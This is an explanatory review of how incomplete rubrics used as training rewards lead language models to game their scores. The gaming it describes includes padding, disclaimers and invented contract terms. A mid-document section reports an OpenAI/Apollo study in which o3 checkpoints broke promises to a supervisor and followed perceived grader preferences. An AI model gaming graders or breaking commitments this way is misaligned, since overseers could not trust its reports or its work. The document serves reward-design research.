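How strongly qualities compete seems to depend on the kind of task. Two AI judges compared answers from rubric-trained and untrained models without seeing any rubric. In creative and other writing, both preferred the trained model almost every time. In medicine, one judge preferred the untrained model in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. In science, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. The writing results are consistent with the omitted qualities improving along with the listed ones, but the judges may also have overlooked the same qualities that the rubrics omit.

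### Staying close to the starting model

Many training runs penalise a model for moving away from the starting model, which should preserve some of the starting model's careful behaviour, including behaviour the rubric does not mention.

The size of the effect follows from a formula. If $\beta$ again sets the strength of the penalty, and training measures the distance from the starting model $\pi_0$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the best policy is

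$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Under the three-criterion contract rubric, the short accurate summary scored 0.8 and the one with an invented penalty clause scored 1.0. Suppose the starting model writes the first kind 90% of the time and the second 10%. With a very strong KL penalty, $\beta=1$, the share of summaries with the invented clause rises only to 12%. With $\beta=0.1$ it rises to 45%, and with $\beta=0.04$ to 94%.

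The penalty limits the damage, but it limits improvement in the same way, because the formula contains only the reward and the starting probabilities. A summary that gains 0.2 by including the notice period gets the same boost as one that gains 0.2 by padding. In the medical runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a larger penalty restored the lost quality only at the point where the model stopped learning. The study's main runs used no penalty.

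Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a more selective form of restraint, in which the optimiser keeps every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain on the objective would then be a real gain. But the optimiser would have to know which attributes to protect, and someone who could list them could have put them in the rubric.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows theoretically that how far a penalty can be trusted depends on how common very large errors in the reward are. If they are extremely rare (the error is "light-tailed"), relaxing the penalty lets the best policy reach ever higher utility. If they are more common ("heavy-tailed"), some policies earn unlimited reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed. A rubric reward between 0 and 1 avoids this particular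 failure because it cannot grow without limit, but in the contract example a difference of 0.2 was still enough to fill the summaries with invented terms.

### Gaps that the policy never samples

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy writes. If a rubric would give full marks to a bizarre answer that the policy never produces, that gap in the rubric has no effect on training. The experiments with deliberately biased judges somewhat support this, since the policy rarely produced the rewarded feature in the two runs without reward hacking.

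The objection is strongest for exploits that require an unusual trick, and most of the trade-offs described so far require none. Answers to the same prompt will already differ in length, number of claims and care, so training only has to favour one end of the existing range. Training also samples many answers. The runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* drew 8 answers to each of 64 prompts at each of 300 steps, or 153,600 answers in all. A habit that appears once in 10,000 answers would turn up about 15 times, though that may be too few for it to spread.

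A more capable model might also find a gap by thinking about how its answer will be scored. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published evidence that reinforcement learning encourages this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can exploit a grader out of habit without representing it, and a reward-seeking model will behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

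That last fact makes reward-seeking hard to detect, since a model that serves its grader acts like one that serves its users whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbook passages to give them opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy's behaviour leans towards what it learned the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

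They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found it could not finish the task without it. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version broke its promise nearly as often before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. The test showed that its honesty depended on what it thought would be rewarded.

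The trend also appeared in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader over users and developers more often, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

Højmark and colleagues explain the trend by noting that following the grader's preferences scores well in many tasks, so training is likely to find it and reinforce it as a general strategy. This would answer the objection about sampling, because a policy that learned the strategy on other tasks could apply it to a new rubric and find a gap that random variation would have missed.

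The model would still have to guess what the rubric contains, because it sees only the prompt. In some of the tests, the prompt itself revealed what the grader rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the OpenAI blog post about the study, gives an example in which a late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues also cite a finding by Anthropic that is closer to rubric training. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would probably check and adjusted their output to suit. According to the blog post, Anthropic monitored that model's internal activity and detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

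None of these experiments trained a model on an incomplete rubric and observed it find the omission by reasoning. Their results still make it unsafe to assume that a gap is harmless just because no one has seen the policy exploit it, but they don't show how often a rubric-trained policy would find a gap this way.

### Errors among the best answers

A developer with limited time has to decide which errors in a rubric to fix first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors in ranking the best answers do by far the most harm, because the optimal policy under a penalty weights answers exponentially by reward. With a penalty strength of $\beta=0.1$, an answer with a reward of 1 gets a boost about 22,000 times as large as one with a reward of 0. Training soon makes low-scoring answers so rare that their exact order hardly matters.

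Their theorem makes this precise. Suppose that the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An answer's quality is then also its chance of beating a random answer from the starting model. The reward depends on true quality alone. It may put answers in the wrong order, but it keeps the scores evenly spread. Write $q(u)$ for the true quality of the answers that receive score $u$. The average quality after training is then

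$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,q(u)\,du, \qquad \text{where } w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

This is a weighted average of true quality, in which the weights $w(u)$ grow exponentially with the score.

With $\beta=0.1$ and a perfect reward, the trained model beats the starting model 90% of the time. Reversing the reward's ranking of the worst fifth of answers lowers this win rate by about 0.002 percentage points, while reversing its ranking of the best fifth lowers it to 84.6%. Zhang and colleagues also find that training on a reward that ranks only the top tenth correctly gives close to the best possible result once the model has moved a moderate distance from its starting point.

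A rubric's omissions are likely to cause errors when it is used to grade strong outputs. Weak contract summaries differ in whether they state the fee or the end date, so the listed criteria give them different scores. Strong summaries state everything on the list, so they differ only in things the rubric leaves out. This is why the complete summary with an invented penalty and the complete summary without one both scored 10/10.

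Zhang and colleagues found such a weakness in rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompts alone. They compared the rubrics' rankings with GPT-4.1's own overall preferences, and the two agreed on 66.2% of pairs of answers from a weaker model and 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. They counted every tie as an error, so the 40.3% does not necessarily mean that the rubrics did worse than a coin toss. When GPT-4.1 repeatedly compared two excellent answers and added criteria for whatever distinguished them, agreement on the stronger model's pairs rose to 49.2%.

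Better rubrics also led to better models. On medical questions, a model trained with the original rubrics beat a fixed competitor in 21.7% of comparisons. A model trained with rubrics refined on a varied set of excellent answers won 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, so part of the gain may be closer agreement with GPT-4.1's judgments. The HealthBench score, which uses criteria written by doctors, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

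The theorem fits omissions only loosely, because it assumes that the reward depends only on true quality and that ties do not occur. When a rubric has an omission, two equally good answers can get different scores, and a good answer can tie with a bad one. The theorem is better evidence for where a grader needs to be accurate than for how much harm a given omission will do.

In longer training runs on medical and financial questions, models trained with the original rubrics improved at first and then declined quickly, both in head-to-head comparisons and on benchmarks. Models trained with the refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer but also began to decline late in training.

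## Whether a rubric can be complete

Refining the rubrics delayed the decline in those longer runs but did not prevent it, which raises the question of whether a rubric can be complete, meaning that it penalises every way of failing its task. A rubric whose only criterion is "the answer is good" is complete, but it does not help the verifier decide what "good" means, which was the reason for writing a rubric. The harder question is whether a rubric can be complete and still consist of statements that a verifier can check one at a time.

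A rubric can be complete for some tasks. If only the final number matters in an arithmetic problem, "the final answer is correct" covers everything. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009), an analysis of how university teachers mark, sets aside certain technical assignments for the same reason. When students design a method for solving a class of problems, the method's quality may depend entirely on how well it works, how efficiently it runs and how it handles difficult cases. Sadler's doubts about completeness concern essays, reports and other open tasks, which are also the tasks for which developers most need rubrics.

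### Listing merits and listing faults

A firm could list every fee, date and duty in a supplier contract that a summary should state, but not every false term that a summary might contain. A summary could invent a late-payment penalty of any size, a renewal clause or a minimum order. It could also mislead without stating anything false, by spending three paragraphs on a trivial clause and half a line on the termination fee.

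Mahmoud and colleagues argue that required content is easier to list than faults. In their count of 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics, criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. In HealthBench the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. A language model sorted the criteria into these two types.

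| What the criterion checks | Share of weight, RubricHub medical rubrics | Share of weight, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| Makes no false statements | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Avoids particular unwanted content | 5.0% | 14.7% |

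These figures cover only the criteria that authors wrote, so they don't show what authors could have written. The doctors who wrote HealthBench's rubrics gave faults more than twice as much weight as the models that wrote RubricHub's did, so part of the imbalance probably comes from how people and models write rubrics. The models were given a sample answer when they drafted their criteria, and it is easier to see from a good answer what to include than what to avoid.

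The split also understates how many errors a rubric catches. "States that the notice period is 90 days" counts as a presence criterion, but a summary that gives the notice period as 30 days loses the points. Presence criteria can catch errors only in the facts they list, and a longer answer can contain more errors outside those facts.

In some tasks, errors may be easier to list than the qualities of a good result. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) studies virtual try-on, in which a model produces a picture of a person wearing a given garment. Many different pictures can be correct, and Chen and colleagues suggest that such tasks have fewer kinds of errors than of correct results. In their method, a judge scores each picture by its errors. Over 60 iterations, the error-based reward stayed slightly above its starting value, while a rubric reward peaked at about iteration 40 and then declined.

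But the judge looked for errors after seeing the picture, so nobody had to foresee them. Making the judge's error lists explicit also worked badly, and the reward fell early in training. The result supports judging faults as they appear, which is different from writing a complete list in advance.

### Breadth against checkability

A rubric does not need a separate criterion for every fault, since one broad criterion can cover endless failures. The price is that the verifier has to know more to apply it. Here are five ways of describing a fault in a summary of the contract with no penalty clause, from narrow to broad:

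| Fault | What the criterion catches | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| States a late-payment penalty | One invented term | The summary |
| States a term not in the contract | Every invented term | The contract |
| Contains a false statement | Errors about the law or the supplier as well | Knowledge of the world |
| Would mislead the reader | Misleading emphasis as well | Knowledge of the reader |
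| Is a bad summary | Everything | The firm's own idea of quality |

The second criterion is worth the effort of checking, because the verifier can compare each statement with a short document. "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements" belongs in the third row, because the verifier would have to check the answer against all of medicine. The last criterion leaves the verifier to judge the whole answer without help from the rubric.

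*C2* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics. Its authors labelled 80 rubrics from the trained model and 80 from the untrained one without knowing which model wrote each. They marked a rubric as faulty if it missed a key requirement or relied solely on abstract criteria such as "Is it accurate?". Training raised the share of rubrics with no fault of any kind from 35.0% to 52.5%.

A broad pass-or-fail criterion also gives an answer with one error the same score as an answer with ten. Long answers often contain at least one error, and when every answer in a group fails, the criterion provides no training signal in favor of those with fewer errors. Counting errors would separate these answers, but the verifier must then decide what counts as a single error and how serious each one is.

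The right breadth for a criterion depends on the verifier. Shan and Shao report that small verifiers may need precise criteria, while larger ones can work with coarser criteria. In EvoLM, a system they describe, the criteria changed during training from "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to statements such as "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48". Almost any verifier can check the second criterion, but it applies to only one problem.

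### Fifty criteria for an essay

Marking schemes for essays commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria. Sadler collected more than 50 from published lists and could have added more. Any scheme of practical length is therefore a sample of the possible criteria, and some essays will have important features that it leaves out. Teachers notice some qualities only when they see them in a student's work, and Sadler thinks that some cannot be put into words, even though experienced markers recognise them.

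A teacher who finds such a quality must either use it, which breaks the promise to students that only the listed criteria count, or ignore it and give a grade the teacher believes is wrong. Sadler reports that teachers commonly adjust the marks on the listed criteria until the total agrees with their overall judgement. In rubric training, a verifier that applies each criterion as written will not make that adjustment, so the wrong total becomes the reward.

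Sadler argues that adding criteria does not solve the problem, because quality also depends on how the parts combine. In a contract summary, stating the termination fee may be useful only if the summary also says that the fee applies before a certain date. Six criteria can interact in 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations, and a weighted sum ignores all of these interactions. A rubric author can write a criterion for an important combination, but the number of combinations roughly doubles with each criterion added.

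Sadler based these observations on conversations with academics and did not measure how often a list led to the wrong grade. Sadler also accepts that nobody can check a "true" grade independently. The argument gives good reason to think that lists for open tasks leave things out, but little evidence of how much the missing parts matter.

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, offer a mathematical argument against fixed lists. For any finite set of criteria $c_1,\dots,c_n$, they prove that some true reward $R$ exists that the criteria do not help to predict. Every weighted sum $S=a_0+a_1c_1+\dots+a_nc_n$ then has an average squared error of at least the variance of $R$:

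$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-S)^2\big]\;\ge\;\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

So even the best weights predict $R$ no better than guessing its average every time. Suppose that half of all summaries state the fee, half invent a term, and the two are unrelated. If the firm cared only about invented terms, knowing whether a summary states the fee would not help predict its quality.

The theorem shows that such a reward exists, but not that anyone wants it. People who write rubrics normally choose criteria because they care about them. Gupta and colleagues say they do not mean the theorem as a refutation of how fixed criteria perform in practice.

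A grader with new criteria for every prompt still gives each answer a single score, so the same construction yields a true reward unrelated to that score. Chen and colleagues nevertheless read the result as proof that fixed rubrics must fail across tasks, and as a reason to write new criteria for each task. Support for prompt-specific rubrics has to come from experiments instead, such as the one in which a generic rubric did worse.

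### How contracts manage without being complete

Economists and lawyers have long accepted that contracts are incomplete. The parties cannot foresee everything, drafting more terms costs money, and a court cannot verify some of the things they care about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that the same causes affect the rewards people design for AI and make faulty rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

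"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" uses the example of a robot that earns reward for moving boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot has no reason to avoid it, because the reward does not mention vases. A human mover whose contract also pays only for moving boxes would walk around the vase. The employer could charge for the breakage or dismiss the mover, other people would disapprove, and the mover might feel guilty. Lawyers say that the contract contains implied terms, which courts and social norms supply when the written terms do not cover a situation.

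A rubric reward has no such backing unless the grader provides it. A verifier that applies the criteria literally, like a court that refuses to recognise implied terms, gives full marks to the summary with the invented penalty. Writing down all the implied terms would not work either, because they depend on circumstances. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that breaking the vase might be right if the boxes held medical equipment that patients urgently needed. They conjecture that any robust solution must let an AI system draw on norms outside its reward.

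Their paper predates today's language models, which have learned much about human expectations from text. A model that has never seen the firm's rubric already has some tendency not to invent contract terms, and a judge model can recognise many faults that nobody listed. The contract analogy explains why the written list will have gaps, and it also suggests two ways to handle them. Parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate once they know more, and a developer can similarly revise the criteria as new failures appear. The parties may also leave a third party to settle what they did not foresee, as a developer does by letting a judge consider more than the listed criteria.

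### Covering only what the policy can reach

A rubric only needs to penalise failures that the policy produces, which is a far smaller task than listing every conceivable bad answer. Rounds of attacking and repairing rubrics level off, which is consistent with the important gaps being limited in number.

Nobody knows in advance which failures a policy can produce, and training changes them. A policy that starts with short summaries may never invent a penalty clause until training with the rubric has made its summaries longer. Someone therefore has to keep sampling the policy's answers and adding criteria to the rubric.

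Longer rubrics make each fault harder to see. Suppose a rubric has $K$ equally weighted criteria and the verifier gets each verdict wrong independently with probability $p$. Two answers differ on one criterion. The expected gap between their scores, divided by the standard deviation of one answer's score, is

$$\frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{K\,p(1-p)}}$$

With $p=0.08$, roughly the rate at which the stronger training verifier disagreed with the panel, the gap is 1.4 standard deviations for 5 criteria and 0.6 for 30. Random mistakes average out as the list grows, but the effect of a single fault shrinks faster. Giving serious faults more weight helps, provided the author knows which ones they are. Criteria may also interfere with one another, as Chen and colleagues note, and naming some qualities can lead a judge to ignore the rest.

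Lists written by experts also take a lot of work. HealthBench needed 262 doctors, and ResearchRubrics, a test of long research reports, took more than 2,800 hours of work for about 2,500 criteria, according to Chen and colleagues. Models write criteria with far less human work, but a verifier still has to apply them to every sampled answer.

### Stronger verifiers

If a broad criterion is too hard for the verifier to apply, the developer can use a stronger model or give the verifier a search tool. "Contains no false statement" then becomes a workable criterion, at least for facts the verifier can look up.

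Checking claims this way costs money at every training step, since checking thirty claims in each of 16 answers takes 480 checks for a single prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues say that their strong verifier was substantially more expensive to run than the weak one, and that this is partly why weak verifiers remain common. A search tool also helps more with false statements than with bloat or misleading emphasis, because a verifier can't look up how much detail a particular reader wants.

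Relying on broad criteria also moves the risk from the rubric to the verifier. The wrong drug dose, for example, passed because the verifier lacked the information to identify the right one.

### Adding an overall score

The simplest way to catch unlisted faults is to ask a judge how good the answer is overall and add that rating to the rubric score. If $R$ is the rubric score, $Q$ the overall rating and $\lambda$ the share given to the rating, the new reward is

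$$R' = (1-\lambda)R+\lambda Q$$

Under the three-criterion contract rubric, the short accurate summary scored 0.8 and the one with the invented penalty scored 1.0. Suppose the judge notices the invention and gives them overall ratings of 0.7 and 0.3. The accurate summary then wins only if $\lambda$, the weight on the overall rating, is greater than one third. If the overall rating were one of ten equally weighted criteria, its weight would be 0.1, which is too small to change the result.

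Sadler observes that an "overall" criterion counts some qualities twice, because the overall impression already includes the qualities on the list. Gunjal and colleagues avoided this in their best runs by having the judge give a single rating instead of summing the scores for each criterion. A single rating can also account for anything the rubric leaves out. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, 8-billion-parameter models trained on such a rating averaged 47.6 in the final evaluation, compared with 29.5 for models trained on summed criteria.

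Experts' judgements of legal work support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues cite JudgmentBench, where rankings from rubric scores correlated with the quality ranking at only 0.150, compared with 0.908 for rankings from direct comparisons of pairs. Missing criteria may not explain the whole difference, though, because comparing two answers may be easier than scoring one.

The drawback is that this brings back the judge's biases, which a rubric was supposed to limit. If the judge favors length and rates the padded summary higher, increasing $\lambda$ makes the reward worse. Human markers have similar weaknesses. Sadler lists studies in which a run of excellent essays lowered the grade of the mediocre one that followed, and in which markers became gradually more lenient or more severe.

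The choice of judge can greatly affect the measured result. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models graded the same systems on criteria written by physicians. Rubric training lowered scores by 28.1 points under one judge and by 8.2 points under the other, which was from the same model family as the training judge. An overall rating depends even more on the judge's discretion than these criteria did.

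Even a judge that never sees the rubric needs instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues told their rubric-free judges to rate completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety before giving an overall score, and to score an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That priority is sensible for medical advice, but the instructions are another written standard and may have gaps of their own.

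### Good enough for a given policy

Sadler proposes a two-part test of whether a list of criteria covers enough. The list fails if someone can find or create an outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion. It also fails if someone can find or create a work that is strong on every criterion but still not good, because the list must then have omitted something.

For training, the test can be less strict. A rubric is good enough if, among the answers the policy can produce, a worse answer never scores as high as a clearly better one. The rubric can miss small differences in quality and failures that the policy can't produce. Ties count against it because, as with the two complete contract summaries, a policy that has learned a bad habit gets no reward for dropping it.

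Nobody can examine every answer that a policy might write, so in practice one can claim only that a stated search, with a stated policy and verifier, found no such case. The value of that claim depends on how hard the search was. Changing the policy or verifier, or training the same policy further, calls for a new search.

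## What happened when models were trained on incomplete rubrics

One way to look for an omission is to train a model on a rubric and then ask judges who haven't seen the rubric whether the model's answers improved. If the trained model wins when judges grade by the rubric but loses when they grade without it, the rubric probably omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues made this comparison in the study that measured how often a policy earns false credit from its verifier.

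### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues' main result comes from the medical run with the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model for five passes over 12,519 medical questions with RubricHub rubrics, then paired its answers to 500 questions with the untrained model's. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared the pairs with and without the rubric. Without it, each judge rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall. Each judge compared every pair in both orders so that any preference for the first answer would cancel out.

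With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so differences between judges don't explain the reversal. Errors by the training verifier don't explain it either, because stronger models applied the same rubric and still favoured the trained model. The fault is therefore in the rubric, by the perfect-verifier test, unless all three judges make the same mistakes when they grade by criteria.

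The reversal also appears on individual questions. 432 questions had a winner under both methods. On 304 of them, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it, while the opposite happened on only 8. Both methods gave the same winner on the other 120.

| Quality (rated without the rubric) | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
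| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Each judge individually scored the trained model higher on completeness but lower overall. The drop in overall score ranged from 0.74 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.39 for Gemini 3 Pro.

### What the policy learned to add

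About nine tenths of the weight in these rubrics is on criteria that reward an answer for including something. The policy met 27.6% of these before training and 42.5% after. On criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content, its success rate slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Multiplying each category's change by its share of the weight shows where the extra reward came from:

| What the criterion checks | Met before | Met after | Effect on the total score, in points |
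|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 21.1% | 33.7% | +6.2 |
| Lists several items | 28.0% | 46.1% | +3.2 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 25.6% | 60.4% | +2.9 |
| Mentions a topic | 35.0% | 58.4% | +0.8 |
| Has a certain style | 54.2% | 59.9% | +0.6 |
| Makes no false statements | 36.2% | 39.1% | +0.1 |
| Avoids particular unwanted content | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

Disclaimers such as "consult a healthcare provider" account for more than a fifth of the gain, although each takes one sentence and requires no medical reasoning. The policy also got worse at avoiding unwanted content, but this lowered its score by only 0.3 points. The gain isn't all padding, since nearly half came from specific statements that the rubric's author considered worth making, and judges without the rubric also found the answers more complete.

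The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims grew too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared eight versions of the model on the same questions, because answers to hard questions meet fewer criteria and contain more errors, which hides the pattern when all questions are pooled. Within a question, versions that met more of the inclusion criteria wrote longer answers (a correlation of 0.53), made more claims (0.44) and made more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to come from making more claims, as in the earlier arithmetic, where an answer with thirty claims was entirely correct far less often than an answer with ten.

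These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because length and the number of criteria met both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together over eight versions of a model will correlate. Mahmoud and colleagues say they have not established a cause.

### Whether the judges only disliked length

Judges without the rubric may have been reacting mostly to length. Of the five qualities they scored, conciseness fell by far the most, and their instructions favoured short, accurate answers over long ones with errors. The scale for factual correctness also depends on length, because it is based on the number of errors: one or two false claims earn a 5, three or four earn a 3, and five or more earn a 1. An answer with three times as many claims and the same error rate would therefore lose points for correctness as well as conciseness. That may be the right way to score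 medical advice, since a patient could act on any one of the false claims, but it means the drops in correctness and conciseness are not independent evidence.

The four main runs allow a rough check:

| Run | Growth in answer length | Change in overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong verifier | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, weak verifier | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
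| Science, strong verifier | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

(The strong medical run's change differs slightly from the 1.02 above, probably because GPT-5.4 alone gave these ratings.) Within each field, the run with longer answers lost more quality. But the science run with the weak verifier lost more than the medical run with the strong one, even though its answers grew less, so length probably doesn't explain all of the loss. A better verifier removed more than half of the damage in both fields, but judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model. Even in the mildest case, science with the strong verifier, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons.

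Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical model on HealthBench questions, where the pattern was weaker. Completeness rose by 0.84 and factual correctness fell by 0.42, but the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of questions, excluding ties. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's rubrics, which give more weight to faults. That cannot explain the smaller drop in ratings, because the model never trained on those rubrics and these judges never saw them. A more likely reason is that training made answers to these questions only 1.7 times as long.

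*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the effect of length directly, using Qwen3 models. Halving the maximum answer length made a rubric-trained medical model's answers 42% shorter, but its score on criteria written by physicians rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. Trimming long answers is therefore not enough. Length could still be harmful, because the shortened answers averaged 6,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model's.

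Judges can also agree that an answer is padded but disagree about whether that makes it worse, which seems to be why the two judges in that study disagreed about science. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred the rubric-trained model's answers, but when it checked the ones it preferred for repetition and unhelpful material, at most 1% passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. It apparently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the padding, while GPT-5.6-luna did not. Whether rubric training made the science answers better or worse therefore depends on how much the reader values completeness.

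The medical evidence is stronger because it includes criteria that practising physicians wrote and that training never used. These criteria check whether the answer suits the person asking, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly. After rubric training, the 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

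DeepSeek-V4-Pro still applied those criteria, and it agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another, scoring 0.62 where the average physician scored 0.65. Its agreement was weakest on complex responses, where it scored 0.45 and the average physician scored 0.57.

The training also seems to have damaged the content of the model's answers more than its knowledge. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, the same model's score fell from 65.2 to 62.6, and an 8-billion-parameter model's score barely changed. Models trained on science rubrics improved on GPQA-Diamond at both sizes.

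### Missing criteria or added-up scores

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes that missing criteria are the main cause. It attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for missing an essential point by collecting several easy ones. To test this, the researchers kept every criterion word for word but sorted the criteria into a few groups, and an answer earned a group's weight only if it met every criterion in the group. In the opposite experiment, they kept the weighted sum and added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

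| Training reward, 4-billion-parameter medical model | Ordinary HealthBench criteria | Physicians' held-out criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Groups rewritten, with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups plus one criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

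Changing how the grader combined the criteria recovered 8.9 points, and filling one gap in the list recovered 8.2. Using both the added criterion and the rewritten groups worked better than using either alone. So the experiments support both explanations about equally. Even the best reward in the table left the model 11 points below where it started.

Adding the criterion also tests whether the omission caused the harm, which the correlations could not do, because it changes the rubric and holds the rest of the training fixed. The criterion has an unfair advantage because it rewards nearly the same thing that the physicians' criteria measure, so *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* leaves it out of its proposed method. That overlap is appropriate for the causal test, which requires adding the missing quality to the reward. When it was added, the quality partly returned, and the score on ordinary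 criteria did not fall.

The criterion worked mainly by discouraging padding, and gave the policy a much weaker incentive to keep its key advice. The training judge marked the criterion as unmet for 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. Adding rubric terms to the answers raised the figure to 81.7%, while deleting each answer's most important sentence raised it only to 57.1%.

Using rubrics to choose examples was less harmful than using them as a reward. A model of the same size trained to imitate RubricHub's published answers, each the best of six by rubric score, scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, well above the untrained model. Picking the best of six optimizes much less strongly for the rubric than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, although the imitated answers may also have had other merits. In a separate set of runs with the weighted sum, most of the drop came in the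 first 50 steps, when the score fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It reached 23.8 by step 300.

### Seeds, model sizes and human readers

The outcome of a training run depends partly on chance, so researchers often repeat the run with different random seeds. Mahmoud and colleagues could afford only one run per setting. Their error bars show how much the results depend on the choice of questions, but not how much they would vary between runs. All four runs went in the same direction, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

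*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its main runs three times at each of two model sizes, and the medical decline appeared every time. The 4-billion-parameter models scored 24.3, 28.4 and 25.1 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model. Scores did not fall in every field. On a common set of four general criteria, such as answering the main request first, rubric training lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing, an improvement the study does not explain.

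The effect of model size is still unclear. Neither study compared judging with and without the rubric for a policy larger than 8 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but only with the weak verifier. A larger model might add facts without adding as many errors, or it might be better at finding what the rubric misses.

Neither study had people compare the trained and untrained answers. Medical and science experts checked how the panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues judged individual criteria, but not the overall preferences on which the main result is based.

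### Reports from other training runs

Leaving the opposite quality out of a reward can produce the opposite failure. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) used a training reward that penalised claims the sources didn't support but did not penalise missing content. In early runs with one model, answers became much shorter within a few steps, because a short answer has fewer chances to include an unsupported claim. A reward made only of rubric criteria had the reverse effect. It gave the best results on unfamiliar kinds of questions, but the answers' grounding in the sources collapsed on the kind used in training. Only a reward that combined the two approaches improved on the starting model in both respects.

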